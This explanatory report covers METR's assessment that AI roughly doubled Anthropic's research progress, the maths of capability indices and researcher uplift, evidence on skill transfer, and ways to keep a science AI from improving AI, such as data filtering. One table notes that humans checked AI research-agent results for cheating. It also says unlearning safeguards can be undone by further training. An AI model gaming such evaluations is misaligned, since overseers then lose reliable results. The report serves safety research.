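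Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. McCandlish accepted that leaving them out makes METR's work harder to check. METR says the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Even the full report might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to fit it together.

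### How an index turns test scores into one ability

METR's main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has one number for its ability, *C*, and each benchmark has one for its difficulty, *D*. A benchmark also has a slope, *a*, which sets how quickly scores rise with ability. The expected score is

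expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

This is an S-shaped (logistic) curve. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and scores change fastest around that point.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. For a model with an ability of 150, *a*(*C* − *D*) is about 0.37 on WeirdML, so the model should score 59%, and about 0.97 on ARC-AGI, so it should score 72%. To raise its score from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 35 more points of ability on WeirdML but only 13 on ARC-AGI.

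Epoch AI works backwards from the known scores, estimating all the abilities, difficulties and slopes together by choosing values that fit. It can then compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' scores connect the tests they did take.

The estimates are less reliable when a benchmark is nearly solved. On ARC-AGI, raising a score from 50% to 52% adds about 0.4 points to estimated ability, but raising it from 95% to 97% adds about 2.5 points. Epoch AI has measured gains of 14 points a year for the best models, so 2.5 points is about two months of progress. A few wrongly graded answers could produce the same change, although the other benchmarks in the index would dilute the error.

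Epoch AI chose the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. These numbers are arbitrary, so a rate of 15 points a year is meaningless on its own, but a rise to 30 shows that progress on the index has sped up.

AECI uses the same method with different data. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, by hugobowne, describes it as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to Anthropic. Few scores connect the internal tests to the public ones, so a model's AECI score isn't directly comparable to its score on Epoch AI's index. Outsiders also can't check what the internal benchmarks contain.

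### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic looks for a speed-up by fitting one straight line to its models' scores up to a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first. The result can depend heavily on the breakpoint. *Over eight months of progress in two* gives two results that Anthropic reported when it announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the breakpoint at the next model, Opus 4.6, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a ratio of more than four.

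The second result is much less reliable because Mythos Preview came only two months after Opus 4.6, so an error of two points in either model's score changes the annual rate by 12 points.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that by October METR had more data, including three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. METR found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the old rate, that year's gains would have taken about two years.

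Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of 1.7 times in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Mowshowitz notes that with only the public models, one could argue that Mythos was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The three unreleased models that also fall on the steeper line make that argument much harder to believe.

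A confidence interval doesn't cover the possibility that the index measures the wrong thing, so METR's overall judgement is more cautious. METR thinks progress is about twice as fast, but wouldn't be surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It limits this judgement to well-specified tasks.

That limit matters because the index is mostly made up of tasks whose answers are easy to check. Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast on these while their research judgement improves much more slowly. OpenAI's figures for its researchers' requests give some reason to suspect this, since agents there became much better at long tasks but hardly more reliable at short ones. But the error could also go the other way, since METR says AECI has sometimes understated how quickly models' real-world effects were growing.

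The speed-up would also look too large if Anthropic's earlier progress had been unusually slow, which METR considers possible. If a normal rate were 20 points a year, rather than the 15.5 in Anthropic's April estimate, a later rate of 29 points would be about 1.5 times normal instead of 1.9. For the industry as a whole, though, progress was fast during METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. Progress on Epoch AI's public index had already sped up in April 2024.

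### How METR arrived at AI as the cause

The 2024 acceleration came around the time of the first reasoning models and was about as large as the one METR found at Anthropic. A new way of training models might therefore nearly double how fast the index rises, even if AI does little of the research. METR had to consider explanations like this before crediting AI.

It is confident about one of them. Anthropic was using more and more computing power to train its models, but that growth had not sped up. If a company triples its training compute every year, the added compute contributes to progress every year, but it doesn't explain why progress became twice as fast in one of those years.

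METR was less sure about the rest. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in the acceleration in late 2025 and that AI's share has grown since. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says a hiring spree, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration but can't explain why it has lasted. A single breakthrough raises the scores of the models that use it. To keep scores rising faster for a year, the company would need more frequent breakthroughs, and the increase in frequency would itself need explaining.

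METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. If the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. This figure is a judgement, because METR couldn't observe Anthropic working without AI. Most of METR's reasoning is also hidden from the public. METR says its staff still disagree, though most of those on the project now accept the estimate that progress has roughly doubled. They had thought a clear acceleration was unlikely, since research tends to get harder and depends on computing power that AI can't supply. Their change of mind after seeing the redacted evidence is a modest reason to take it seriously.

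Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* reports scepticism about the findings from David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both giving personal views. One objection was that the findings lacked empirical rigour, largely because of the redactions. Another was that Anthropic's progress seems to be driven by spending on computing power, which is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.

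Anthropic has had more to spend. Todd estimates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that its revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. But the sceptics and METR could both be right, because they are partly answering different questions. Spending could explain most of Anthropic's progress even if AI explains most of the increase in the speed of that progress.

A stronger version of the objection is that spending also caused the increase. METR's finding about training compute doesn't settle this, because Anthropic also needs computing power for experiments and for running its agents. If it bought many more chips for experiments in 2026, its researchers could have made faster progress even with the same AI tools. Spending on agents is harder to classify, because it pays for both computing power and the AI's help. The breakdown of progress that Anthropic redacted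 might contain the answer.

People were still directing the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was speeding up research mainly by assisting them, and that it did little of the work fully autonomously. McCandlish likewise cited METR's conclusion that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. METR saw some signs that autonomous work would soon matter more.

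METR also saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It wasn't confident of this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more information. Without such a shortage, better models could speed up research further and bring the next improvements sooner.

### What eight times as much code implies

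Another way to estimate AI's contribution is to start with researchers' output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In July, Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who worked on its time-horizon paper, asked what such a rise would imply about research speed. Kwa was writing for himself, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

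Eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research, because researchers also read, discuss, plan and interpret results. Kwa wanted to find the researcher uplift, *U*, which is how many times faster researchers would have to do everything to gain as much as they do from AI. He assumed that before AI, researchers spent half their time coding, and that AI doesn't help with the other half.

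The simplest version uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

*Y* = *q*ₙ^β × *q*ₒ^(1−β)

Here *Y* is research output, *q*ₙ is the amount of code, *q*ₒ is the amount of other work and β is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code rises by a factor *M* and other work stays the same, then the uplift is *U* = *M*^β. With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.83.

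This formula assumes a particular relationship between code and other work. They might instead be strong complements, like left and right shoes, so that more of one is nearly useless without more of the other. Or they might be close substitutes, like butter and margarine, so that a researcher can make up for less planning by writing and testing more code. Kwa used a more general formula with an elasticity of substitution, ε, which is below 1 for complements, 1 for Cobb-Douglas and above 1 for substitutes:

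*U* = [β*g*^(ε−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(ε−1))

The new quantity, *g*, is how many times as much coding a researcher gets done in an hour with AI as without it. It isn't known directly, but if researchers divide their time in the most productive way, it satisfies *M* = *g*^ε / *U*^(ε−1).

The calculation is easiest when ε is 2. The first formula becomes *U* = 0.5*g* + 0.5, and the second becomes 8 = *g*²/*U*. Together they give a *g* of about 4.8 and a *U* of about 2.9. Kwa's results for other values are surprisingly similar:

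| Elasticity (ε) | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code and other work are complements, researchers spend less time coding as it gets faster. An eightfold rise in total code then requires an enormous speed-up in coding, which frees up a lot of time for other work. If they are substitutes, researchers spend nearly all their time coding, so a smaller speed-up per hour is enough to produce the same rise. The two effects almost cancel out.

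Under these assumptions, code and other research work cannot be perfect complements. Even if coding took no time, researchers could only double their other work, by giving it the half of their day they used to spend on code. They would then need only twice as much code, not eight times as much.

The close agreement in the table is partly luck. Kwa shows that the uplift is least sensitive to the elasticity when *M* is about 7.4 (the square of e), and Anthropic's figure happens to be near that. If code output rose twentyfold, the same formulas would give an uplift of 3.4 for an elasticity of 0.5, and 6.0 for an elasticity of 2. So the method will become less informative if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

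Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, such as the code for a large experiment. This lowered the uplift to between 2.33 and 2.66. His central estimate was about 2.5.

### Whether the code is worth as much

All of this assumes that a line of code written in 2026 is worth as much as one written before AI, and it may well be worth less. In a 2025 METR trial, developers allowed to use AI wrote an estimated 1.22 to 2.57 times as much code per task. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold rise by the middle estimate, 1.83, leaves a factor of 4.4. With that factor, Kwa's version with routine and important code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

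He doubts that longer code explains much more than this. Output per person was already 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI was writing most of the code, and it later rose to 5.8 times and then eight times. Newer models don't seem much wordier than earlier ones.

Some of the extra code may also have little value. Kwa has seen colleagues at METR use AI to make things they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that diagrams how a project's tasks depend on one another. Researchers may also write more code because it has become more fun, which would violate the assumption that they divide their time most productively.

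Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, thinks these problems could invalidate the argument. If AI's code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, the real increase is closer to 2.5 times than eight, which gives an uplift of only about 1.6 under Cobb-Douglas. Kwa's answer depends on how useful the code was, which Anthropic could investigate much better than outsiders can because it has the records. He also points to an error that would make the estimate too low. If AI made the rest of researchers' work just 1.3 times as productive, the uplift would rise from 2.83 to 3.22.

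Researcher uplift still isn't the same as the speed of AI progress, because research also needs computing power. Kwa uses a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (increase in computing power)^0.45

With computing power unchanged, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of about 3.5. This would explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI's contribution was well short of a doubling, even if its researchers were already more than twice as productive. Anthropic also said at the time that the gains were mostly in carrying out engineering work, not in research judgement.

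Kwa's estimate fits METR's later one fairly well. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling, it makes progress about 1.8 times as fast, which requires a researcher uplift of about 2.9 under Greenblatt's formula. The match shouldn't count for much, because the estimates use different starting periods, METR's is for several months later, and the exponents in the formula are rough guesses. The formula also supports part of the sceptics' case. Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which under the formula multiplies effective research input by about 1.6 a year without any help from AI.

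### What staff say about their own productivity

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures in informal internal Slack polls. In October, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the figure staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR considered the polls very weak evidence. People answered without much thought, and one person's gain on their own work isn't the same as a gain for the company. Under Greenblatt's formula, if everyone did all their work 12 times as fast, progress would be about 3.9 times as fast, which is still above the top of METR's range. The employees may be right about some tasks but wrong about their work as a whole, because they may be thinking mostly of the tasks that AI does well.

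People can also be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, 16 experienced software developers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on a random selection of them. Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reprints the results. The developers thought afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but AI had actually increased it by 19%. The models were far weaker than today's, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps now, but it is a good reason to distrust people's own estimates.

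METR had made a similar complaint about Anthropic's official reporting. In February 2026 Anthropic published a risk report arguing that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The report relied partly on a survey of staff who used Opus 4.6. METR reviewed part of the report in May and objected to the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options. It also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

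METR agreed that the risk was very low, but mainly because of evidence that had appeared since Opus 4.6 came out, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. It also criticised Anthropic for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before being able to do all of it. Six months later, METR concluded that roughly this was happening, with people in charge and AI assisting them.

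Anthropic stated in its next risk report, in August, that its models had not yet produced two years of progress in one year, a threshold in its safety policy. The company invited METR to examine that claim, which led to the 11-week assessment. METR also read a private version of the report and other internal data. METR concluded that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

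## What the cases show about where the skill comes from

In the seven cases, AI does best at machine-learning research when people have chosen the target and a program can score the result. The source of this skill is harder to identify from the cases because companies rarely disclose what they train their models to do.

| Case | What the AI tried to improve | Automatic score? | Trained on such work? | What people did | Result |
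|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Kernels, training code and small models | Yes, usually while the agent works | Not disclosed; METR published the tasks in 2024 | Chose the tasks and wrote the scoring | In 2024, ahead of experts at two hours and behind at 32 |
| MLE-bench | Prediction models for old Kaggle competitions | Yes, but only after submission | Some agents practised on similar competitions | Chose the data and the measure, built the scaffolds | Medals in 17% of attempts in 2024 and over 70% in 2026 |
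| AlphaEvolve | Google's kernels, job scheduling and chip circuits | Yes | Not disclosed | Chose the targets, wrote the evaluators, checked the results | Gemini's training time down by 1% |
| Speedrun and post-training tests | Ways of training small language models | Yes | Not disclosed | Set the rules, re-ran results, looked for cheating | Up to 1.5% faster on a heavily optimised recipe; 82% of the gap to the human record on the optimiser track |
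| Whole research projects | Papers, replications and alignment methods | Only for some | Mostly not disclosed | Usually chose the question and judged the papers | Beat researchers' ideas where an evaluator existed; two papers rejected where none did |
| OpenAI and Google | Researchers' everyday tasks | Not for many of them | Yes for writing kernels, otherwise not disclosed | Set priorities and assigned the tasks | OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided |
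| Anthropic | The company's next models | Yes for most of the index | Not disclosed | Directed the research | Progress about twice as fast, which METR credits mostly to AI |

Direct training could explain the link between automatic scoring and success just as well as the evaluator could, because companies can use the same kind of score for reinforcement learning before they release a model. An evaluator also isn't always necessary, since OpenAI's agents completed many tasks that had no scoring program.

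People also chose the target in nearly every case, so the cases contain little evidence about whether AI can choose targets well. The column on training matters most for transfer, but it is mostly blank. Filling that gap requires other kinds of evidence, mostly from outside AI research.

### One dimension behind many benchmarks

Models that do well in one field generally do well in others, as we would expect if they drew on a shared general ability. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) collected the scores of 77 pretrained models on eight benchmarks, including tests of general knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that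 captures the most of what is left, and so on.

The first component captured nearly 80% of the variation, and it was roughly an average of all the benchmarks. Adding a component for mathematics and coding and another mainly for programming brought the total to about 97%. Ruan and colleagues also used these components in a formula for predicting how well models would do as agents. Fitted to weaker models, it accurately predicted GPT-4's scores on two collections of agent tasks, and programming skill contributed heavily to the predictions. The ordinary benchmarks didn't require a model to act over many steps, so this is fairly good evidence that general skills were carrying over to agent work in 2024.

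Newer and harder benchmarks look less one-dimensional. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first component captures only about half of the variation, though Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Epoch AI also compared benchmarks in pairs and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as a second coding test would.

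### Why correlated skills may still be separable

Shoe size and vocabulary are correlated among children because both increase with age, but buying a child bigger shoes doesn't teach it any words. AI skills could be correlated for a similar reason. Suppose that a company improves its models' chemistry and their AI research through separate work, at the same pace. A model's chemistry score is *T* + *C* and its AI research score is *T* + *R*, where *T* depends only on when the company released it, and *C* and *R* are unrelated quirks of equal variance. The correlation between the two scores is

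Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*C*))

If release dates contribute three times as much variance as the quirks, the correlation is 0.75, close to what Epoch AI found. Yet in this example, getting better at chemistry doesn't improve AI research, and the AI research score would stop rising if the company stopped working on it. Epoch AI acknowledges that benchmarks whose results span many years tend to show higher correlations. METR's time horizons, for instance, run from GPT-2 in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models that far apart rank the same way on almost any test.

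Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean this kind of correlation between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. An AI could therefore be good at everything because its developers worked on everything. Epoch AI calls this the "contingent" explanation, in which developers have to pay for each improvement separately but customers want all of them. In the "deep" explanation, one underlying ability governs how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so raising it improves everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same under either explanation.

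A single index can't show whether these skills come from one ability, because its formula assumes that they do. The choice of benchmarks could also mislead. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that people design and use benchmarks that distinguish between current frontier models, so the collection isn't a neutral sample of what AI can do.

Epoch AI found a hint of the contingent explanation in the second component of its data, which it called "Claudiness". Models that score high on it are good at agent tasks but relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest scorers were all Claude models, and the five lowest were all from OpenAI. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, which evidently hadn't made Claude exceptional at mathematics. However, the component was only borderline significant, and one company's models can be slightly better at a skill even if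 that skill depends mostly on general ability.

An unusual benchmark that companies hadn't trained for would be a better test. WeirdML, a machine learning benchmark, comes close. Models write programs that learn from odd datasets, with only five attempts and no other tools. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on Epoch AI's own index, METR's time horizons and a set of mathematics benchmarks, but that progress on a version of WeirdML didn't accelerate. Epoch AI suggests that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on working under such tight limits.

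If that is right, the extra progress in mathematics and programming mostly did not carry over to a related machine-learning task. But Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change. WeirdML scores also kept rising at their old pace, so something was still making models better at the test.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes a broader comparison, estimating time horizons from published scores on nine benchmarks. Horizons for science questions, mathematics contests and programming were about 50 to 200 minutes, all doubling every two to six months. Horizons for tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. The similar rates could reflect a shared ability or companies improving all of these skills at once.

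The different levels are also compatible with a shared ability, since one small weakness can hold back an otherwise capable model. One computer-use benchmark's developers attributed 75% of the failures they examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. METR also included Tesla's self-driving software, whose horizon was doubling only about every 20 months. Because that is a separate system built for driving, its slower progress is little evidence about how skills are related within one model.

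### Training on one skill and testing another

Researchers can study transfer more directly by changing a model's training and seeing what else changes. They have done this on a small scale, most often with mathematics. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems alone. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning, in which it learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other with reinforcement learning.

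Both versions became much better at mathematics, but only the one trained with reinforcement learning improved at programming. Its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 29.7% to 40.6%, while the score of the version trained to imitate solutions fell to 21.9%. The imitation-trained version also dropped from 69.2% to 42.3% on a standard test of following instructions, while the other stayed at about 70%. Huan and colleagues saw a similar difference between the two methods in more than 20 published models. Whether a skill transfers can therefore depend on how a model learned it, even when the training problems are the same.

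They summarised transfer with an index:

transfer = 100 × (average relative gain on other tests) / (average relative gain in mathematics)

The model trained with reinforcement learning scored about 80 on this index for other kinds of reasoning, but that score overstates how broadly the benefit carried over, because most of it comes from one planning test, ACPBench. The model's score on that test rose from 10.7% to 65.4%, a relative gain of more than 500%. Without ACPBench, the index would be only about 15.

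The low starting score is also doubtful. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, measured the same untrained model at 54.3% on ACPBench, so the earlier figure probably had more to do with how the test was set up than with an inability to plan. They repeated the reinforcement learning with the same mathematics problems, both on Qwen and on Google's Gemma-3-12B. The results, in percent before and after training, show how much can depend on the model:

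| Test | Qwen, 2025 experiment | Qwen, 2026 experiment | Gemma, 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 60.4 → 87.8 | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 → 40.6 | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 → 57.7 | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 → 65.4 | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 → 70.0 | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

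Training Qwen on mathematics improved its programming and science in both experiments, though less in the second. Gemma got slightly worse at science and planning, but it had gained only two points in mathematics, so there was little improvement to transfer. Training on coding also helped with mathematics. When Cheng and colleagues added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's 48,000 mathematics problems, it scored 46.2% on a difficult mathematics contest, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone.

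### What carries over

Cheng and colleagues think that reinforcement learning mainly changes which approaches a model prefers. They compared 16 solutions by Qwen to each of 240 questions before training with 16 after. The average number of different approaches per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, for example, Qwen used three different methods before training and only the most efficient of them afterwards. About 13% of the later solutions used an approach that hadn't appeared in the earlier ones.

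They also worked out what this would mean for transfer in a simplified model with a single training problem. Suppose that training multiplies the odds of choosing an approach that works on that problem by *k*. On another problem, it multiplies the odds of choosing the same approaches by

*k*^*c*

where *c* measures how similar the two problems look to the model. If *k* is 16 and *c* is 0.5, the odds on the new problem rise fourfold, for example from one in four to even. This helps if the approaches suit the new problem and hurts if they don't, so similarity alone doesn't guarantee a benefit. By this account, habits that suit both biology and AI research, such as repeating borderline experiments, should carry over well.

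Subjects that call for similar reasoning seem to help each other most. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compared 18 published models with the models they had started from. Those trained on mathematics, code or both gained an average of 11.1 points in mathematics and 5.8 in code, but lost 0.3 on knowledge-heavy questions in fields such as law and medicine. Hu and colleagues then trained three copies of a small model, one on mathematics, one on code and one on knowledge-heavy subjects. Training on mathematics improved scores in code, but training on either mathematics or code lowered scores on the knowledge-heavy questions.

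Transfer can also be uneven. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training a small model on any of four subjects improved its mathematics, but its logic and puzzle scores barely improved unless it was trained on those subjects specifically. *Falcon-H1R* (2026) reports that training on code alone generalised less well than training on mathematics alone.

If larger models behave like these small ones, practice on checkable problems would improve a model's engineering in AI research more than its judgement, which depends more on knowledge of the field. The cases roughly fit this pattern.

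Experiments with agents are closer to a researcher's daily work, and their results are mixed. In *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026), a model was trained on office tasks that included no software engineering. Its success rate at fixing problems in real software projects rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), a model trained on coding tasks improved on all six benchmarks. Its success rate rose by more than 14 percentage points on a benchmark that involved building software over several hours, which was unlike anything in its training.

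Other agents' skills transferred much less well. Models tuned for SWE-bench, a popular test of repairing software, generally didn't get better at other coding tasks, according to *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026). In *CoTrace* (2026), two trained versions of a model solved 10 and 12 more tasks than the original on one benchmark. On a different benchmark with a different scaffold, one did no better than the original and the other solved about one more task out of 89. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that small agents trained in one environment gained just over three points on average when moved to others, with losses in some cases.

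These studies differ too much in their models and training tasks to give a typical amount of transfer, and none tested transfer to AI research. The closest parallel is probably the transfer from office work to software engineering. It suggests that an agent can get somewhat better at technical work by practising something else, perhaps because both require it to keep track of a long task and use tools correctly.

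### Models that have practised AI research

Direct training on machine-learning engineering clearly works. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes a model with only 3 billion parameters that trained on 12 tasks from MLE-bench. It got the best score on eight of them, ahead of much larger models that had only been given instructions, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In a competition to score students' essays, its score rose from 0.33 to 0.75, close to Claude's 0.79. The comparison favoured the small model, because its result was the best of 128 attempts after training on the same tasks. Still, a model doesn't need much general ability to become good at a particular kind of machine-learning problem.

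Such training used to be slow, because each attempt at a task means training another model. In *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Meta's researchers reduced the delay by turning 60 of MLE-bench's tasks into 848 new ones with only 50 to 200 examples each, which cut the average running time of a program from 196 seconds to 14. They then trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on the new tasks and tested it on the 22 easier competitions, which they had kept out of the training. It won medals in six, up from three before training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a much larger model, won medals in seven with the same scaffold.

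The trained model had learned something more general than how to use one scaffold, because it also improved in a scaffold it hadn't trained with and on a separate collection of Kaggle competitions. But in the AIDE scaffold, it won no more medals than before. With only 22 competitions, one medal is worth 4.5 percentage points, so small differences between the scaffolds mean little.

Public benchmarks are also becoming training material. *ML-Agent* (2025) describes an agent trained on nine machine-learning tasks, five of them from MLE-bench, and tested on ten others from the same benchmark. *MLE-Dojo* (2025) offers 150 tasks for training such agents. Even if a company avoided MLE-bench's tasks, hundreds of synthetic versions might teach much the same skills.

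It is often unclear what should count as training on AI research. A quarter of Meta's synthetic tasks were about healthcare, and others were about retail and manufacturing. A company that wanted an AI to analyse medical images might give it this kind of practice without having AI research in mind. The model would learn to clean data, choose a network and tell a real improvement from a lucky one, all of which would also help it improve AI.

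Direct training is unlikely to explain all of the skill. The models that beat experts in RE-Bench's two-hour comparison came out before METR published the seven tasks, and the tasks are so varied that developers are unlikely to have trained the models on all of them. The most likely explanation is that pretraining and general coding practice supply most of the engineering skill, and that direct training strengthens the parts a program can score. Evaluators then let an agent get more out of the skill it has. People outside the companies don't know how much each contributes in today's best models, because training on AI tasks has become easier and more common since 2024.

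### AlphaFold and other narrow systems

Some AI systems are excellent at a science but can't do machine-learning research at all. AlphaFold, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Two of its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. AlphaFold can't write a program, read a paper or suggest a better way to train a neural network. Learning to predict protein structures never gave it these abilities, so nobody had to remove them. Epoch AI makes the same point about AlphaGo, which was better than any human at the board game Go but couldn't do anything else.

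An AI can therefore reach the frontier on an important scientific problem without becoming able to improve itself. AlphaFold did this by handling only one part of the science. People recognised that protein structure was a problem worth solving, collected the known structures, designed the network and decided what to do with its predictions. A general science AI would have to do most of this work itself, and these are the parts that overlap with machine-learning research.

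General models have also tended to overtake specialised ones where general training works well. Epoch AI notes that language models trained to predict the next piece of text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. No such model has made AlphaFold obsolete, perhaps because general text contains much less about the exact positions of atoms than about grammar or programming.

A large enough collection of narrow systems might cover a good deal of science, but someone would have to build each one. The people who built AlphaFold did machine-learning research, trying out network designs, training them and comparing the results. If a science AI were asked to build a comparable system to predict how new catalysts behave, it would have to do the same kind of research.

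## What this implies for a science AI that must not improve AI

A developer could try to stop a science AI from improving AI by leaving the ability out of the model, training the model to decline such work, or withholding what the work requires, such as computing power, access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and human permission. Leaving the ability out is the most attractive option because nobody would have to rely on the AI to obey or on the company to restrain itself. But it fits the seven cases least well, because much of the skill used to improve AI in those cases was ordinary technical skill.

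### Filtering biology out of the training data

The best evidence that developers can keep knowledge out of a language model comes from research on biological weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text about dangerous biology from the pretraining data and tested whether the resulting models lacked that knowledge. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens.

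A program first searched every document for terms such as "pathogen", using a list that a language model had compiled from about 24,000 documents on the subject. About 92% of the pretraining documents had few enough of these terms to go straight into the training data. The stricter filter removed the rest. A milder version had a small language model read the flagged documents from the last stage of training, and kept roughly half of them. The whole process used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

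O'Brien and colleagues tested the models with multiple-choice questions on subjects such as virology. They had to discard many questions because a model could often answer without knowing any biology. The longest answer was correct 46% of the time. On a harder version of the test, which didn't show the model the possible answers side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. They still did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge and common sense.

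The ignorance also lasted when the researchers trained the filtered models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps. These models resisted the training more than ten times as well as models with the best existing safeguards.

Those other safeguards included a form of unlearning, which tries to suppress knowledge that a model already has. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, a method that scrambles the model's internal activity when it processes dangerous material and leaves its other activity alone. It worked about as well as filtering at first, but further training on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid the effect, while the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. One explanation is that training a finished model rarely changes its knowledge and mostly makes shallow changes that hide it. According to O'Brien and colleagues, unlearning methods in general are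 vulnerable to attack, hard to evaluate and prone to side effects.

Filtering has limits too. The models were small by current standards, and nobody asked them to carry out a project. They could also use dangerous information if it appeared in the text they were given. The further training they resisted was only about 0.06% as long as the original training, which the researchers accept isn't much. The researchers expected the shortage of good data on dangerous biology to be a bigger obstacle to restoring the knowledge.

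### Whether the method extends to a skill

Machine-learning research takes general skills as well as specific facts. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, and fails for general tendencies, such as rudeness, that a model can pick up almost anywhere. By that reasoning, a filter might remove a model's knowledge of how attention works or how a language model's loss falls with size, but it couldn't remove programming, statistics or the habit of repeating a doubtful experiment, because these come from every technical field and a science AI needs them.

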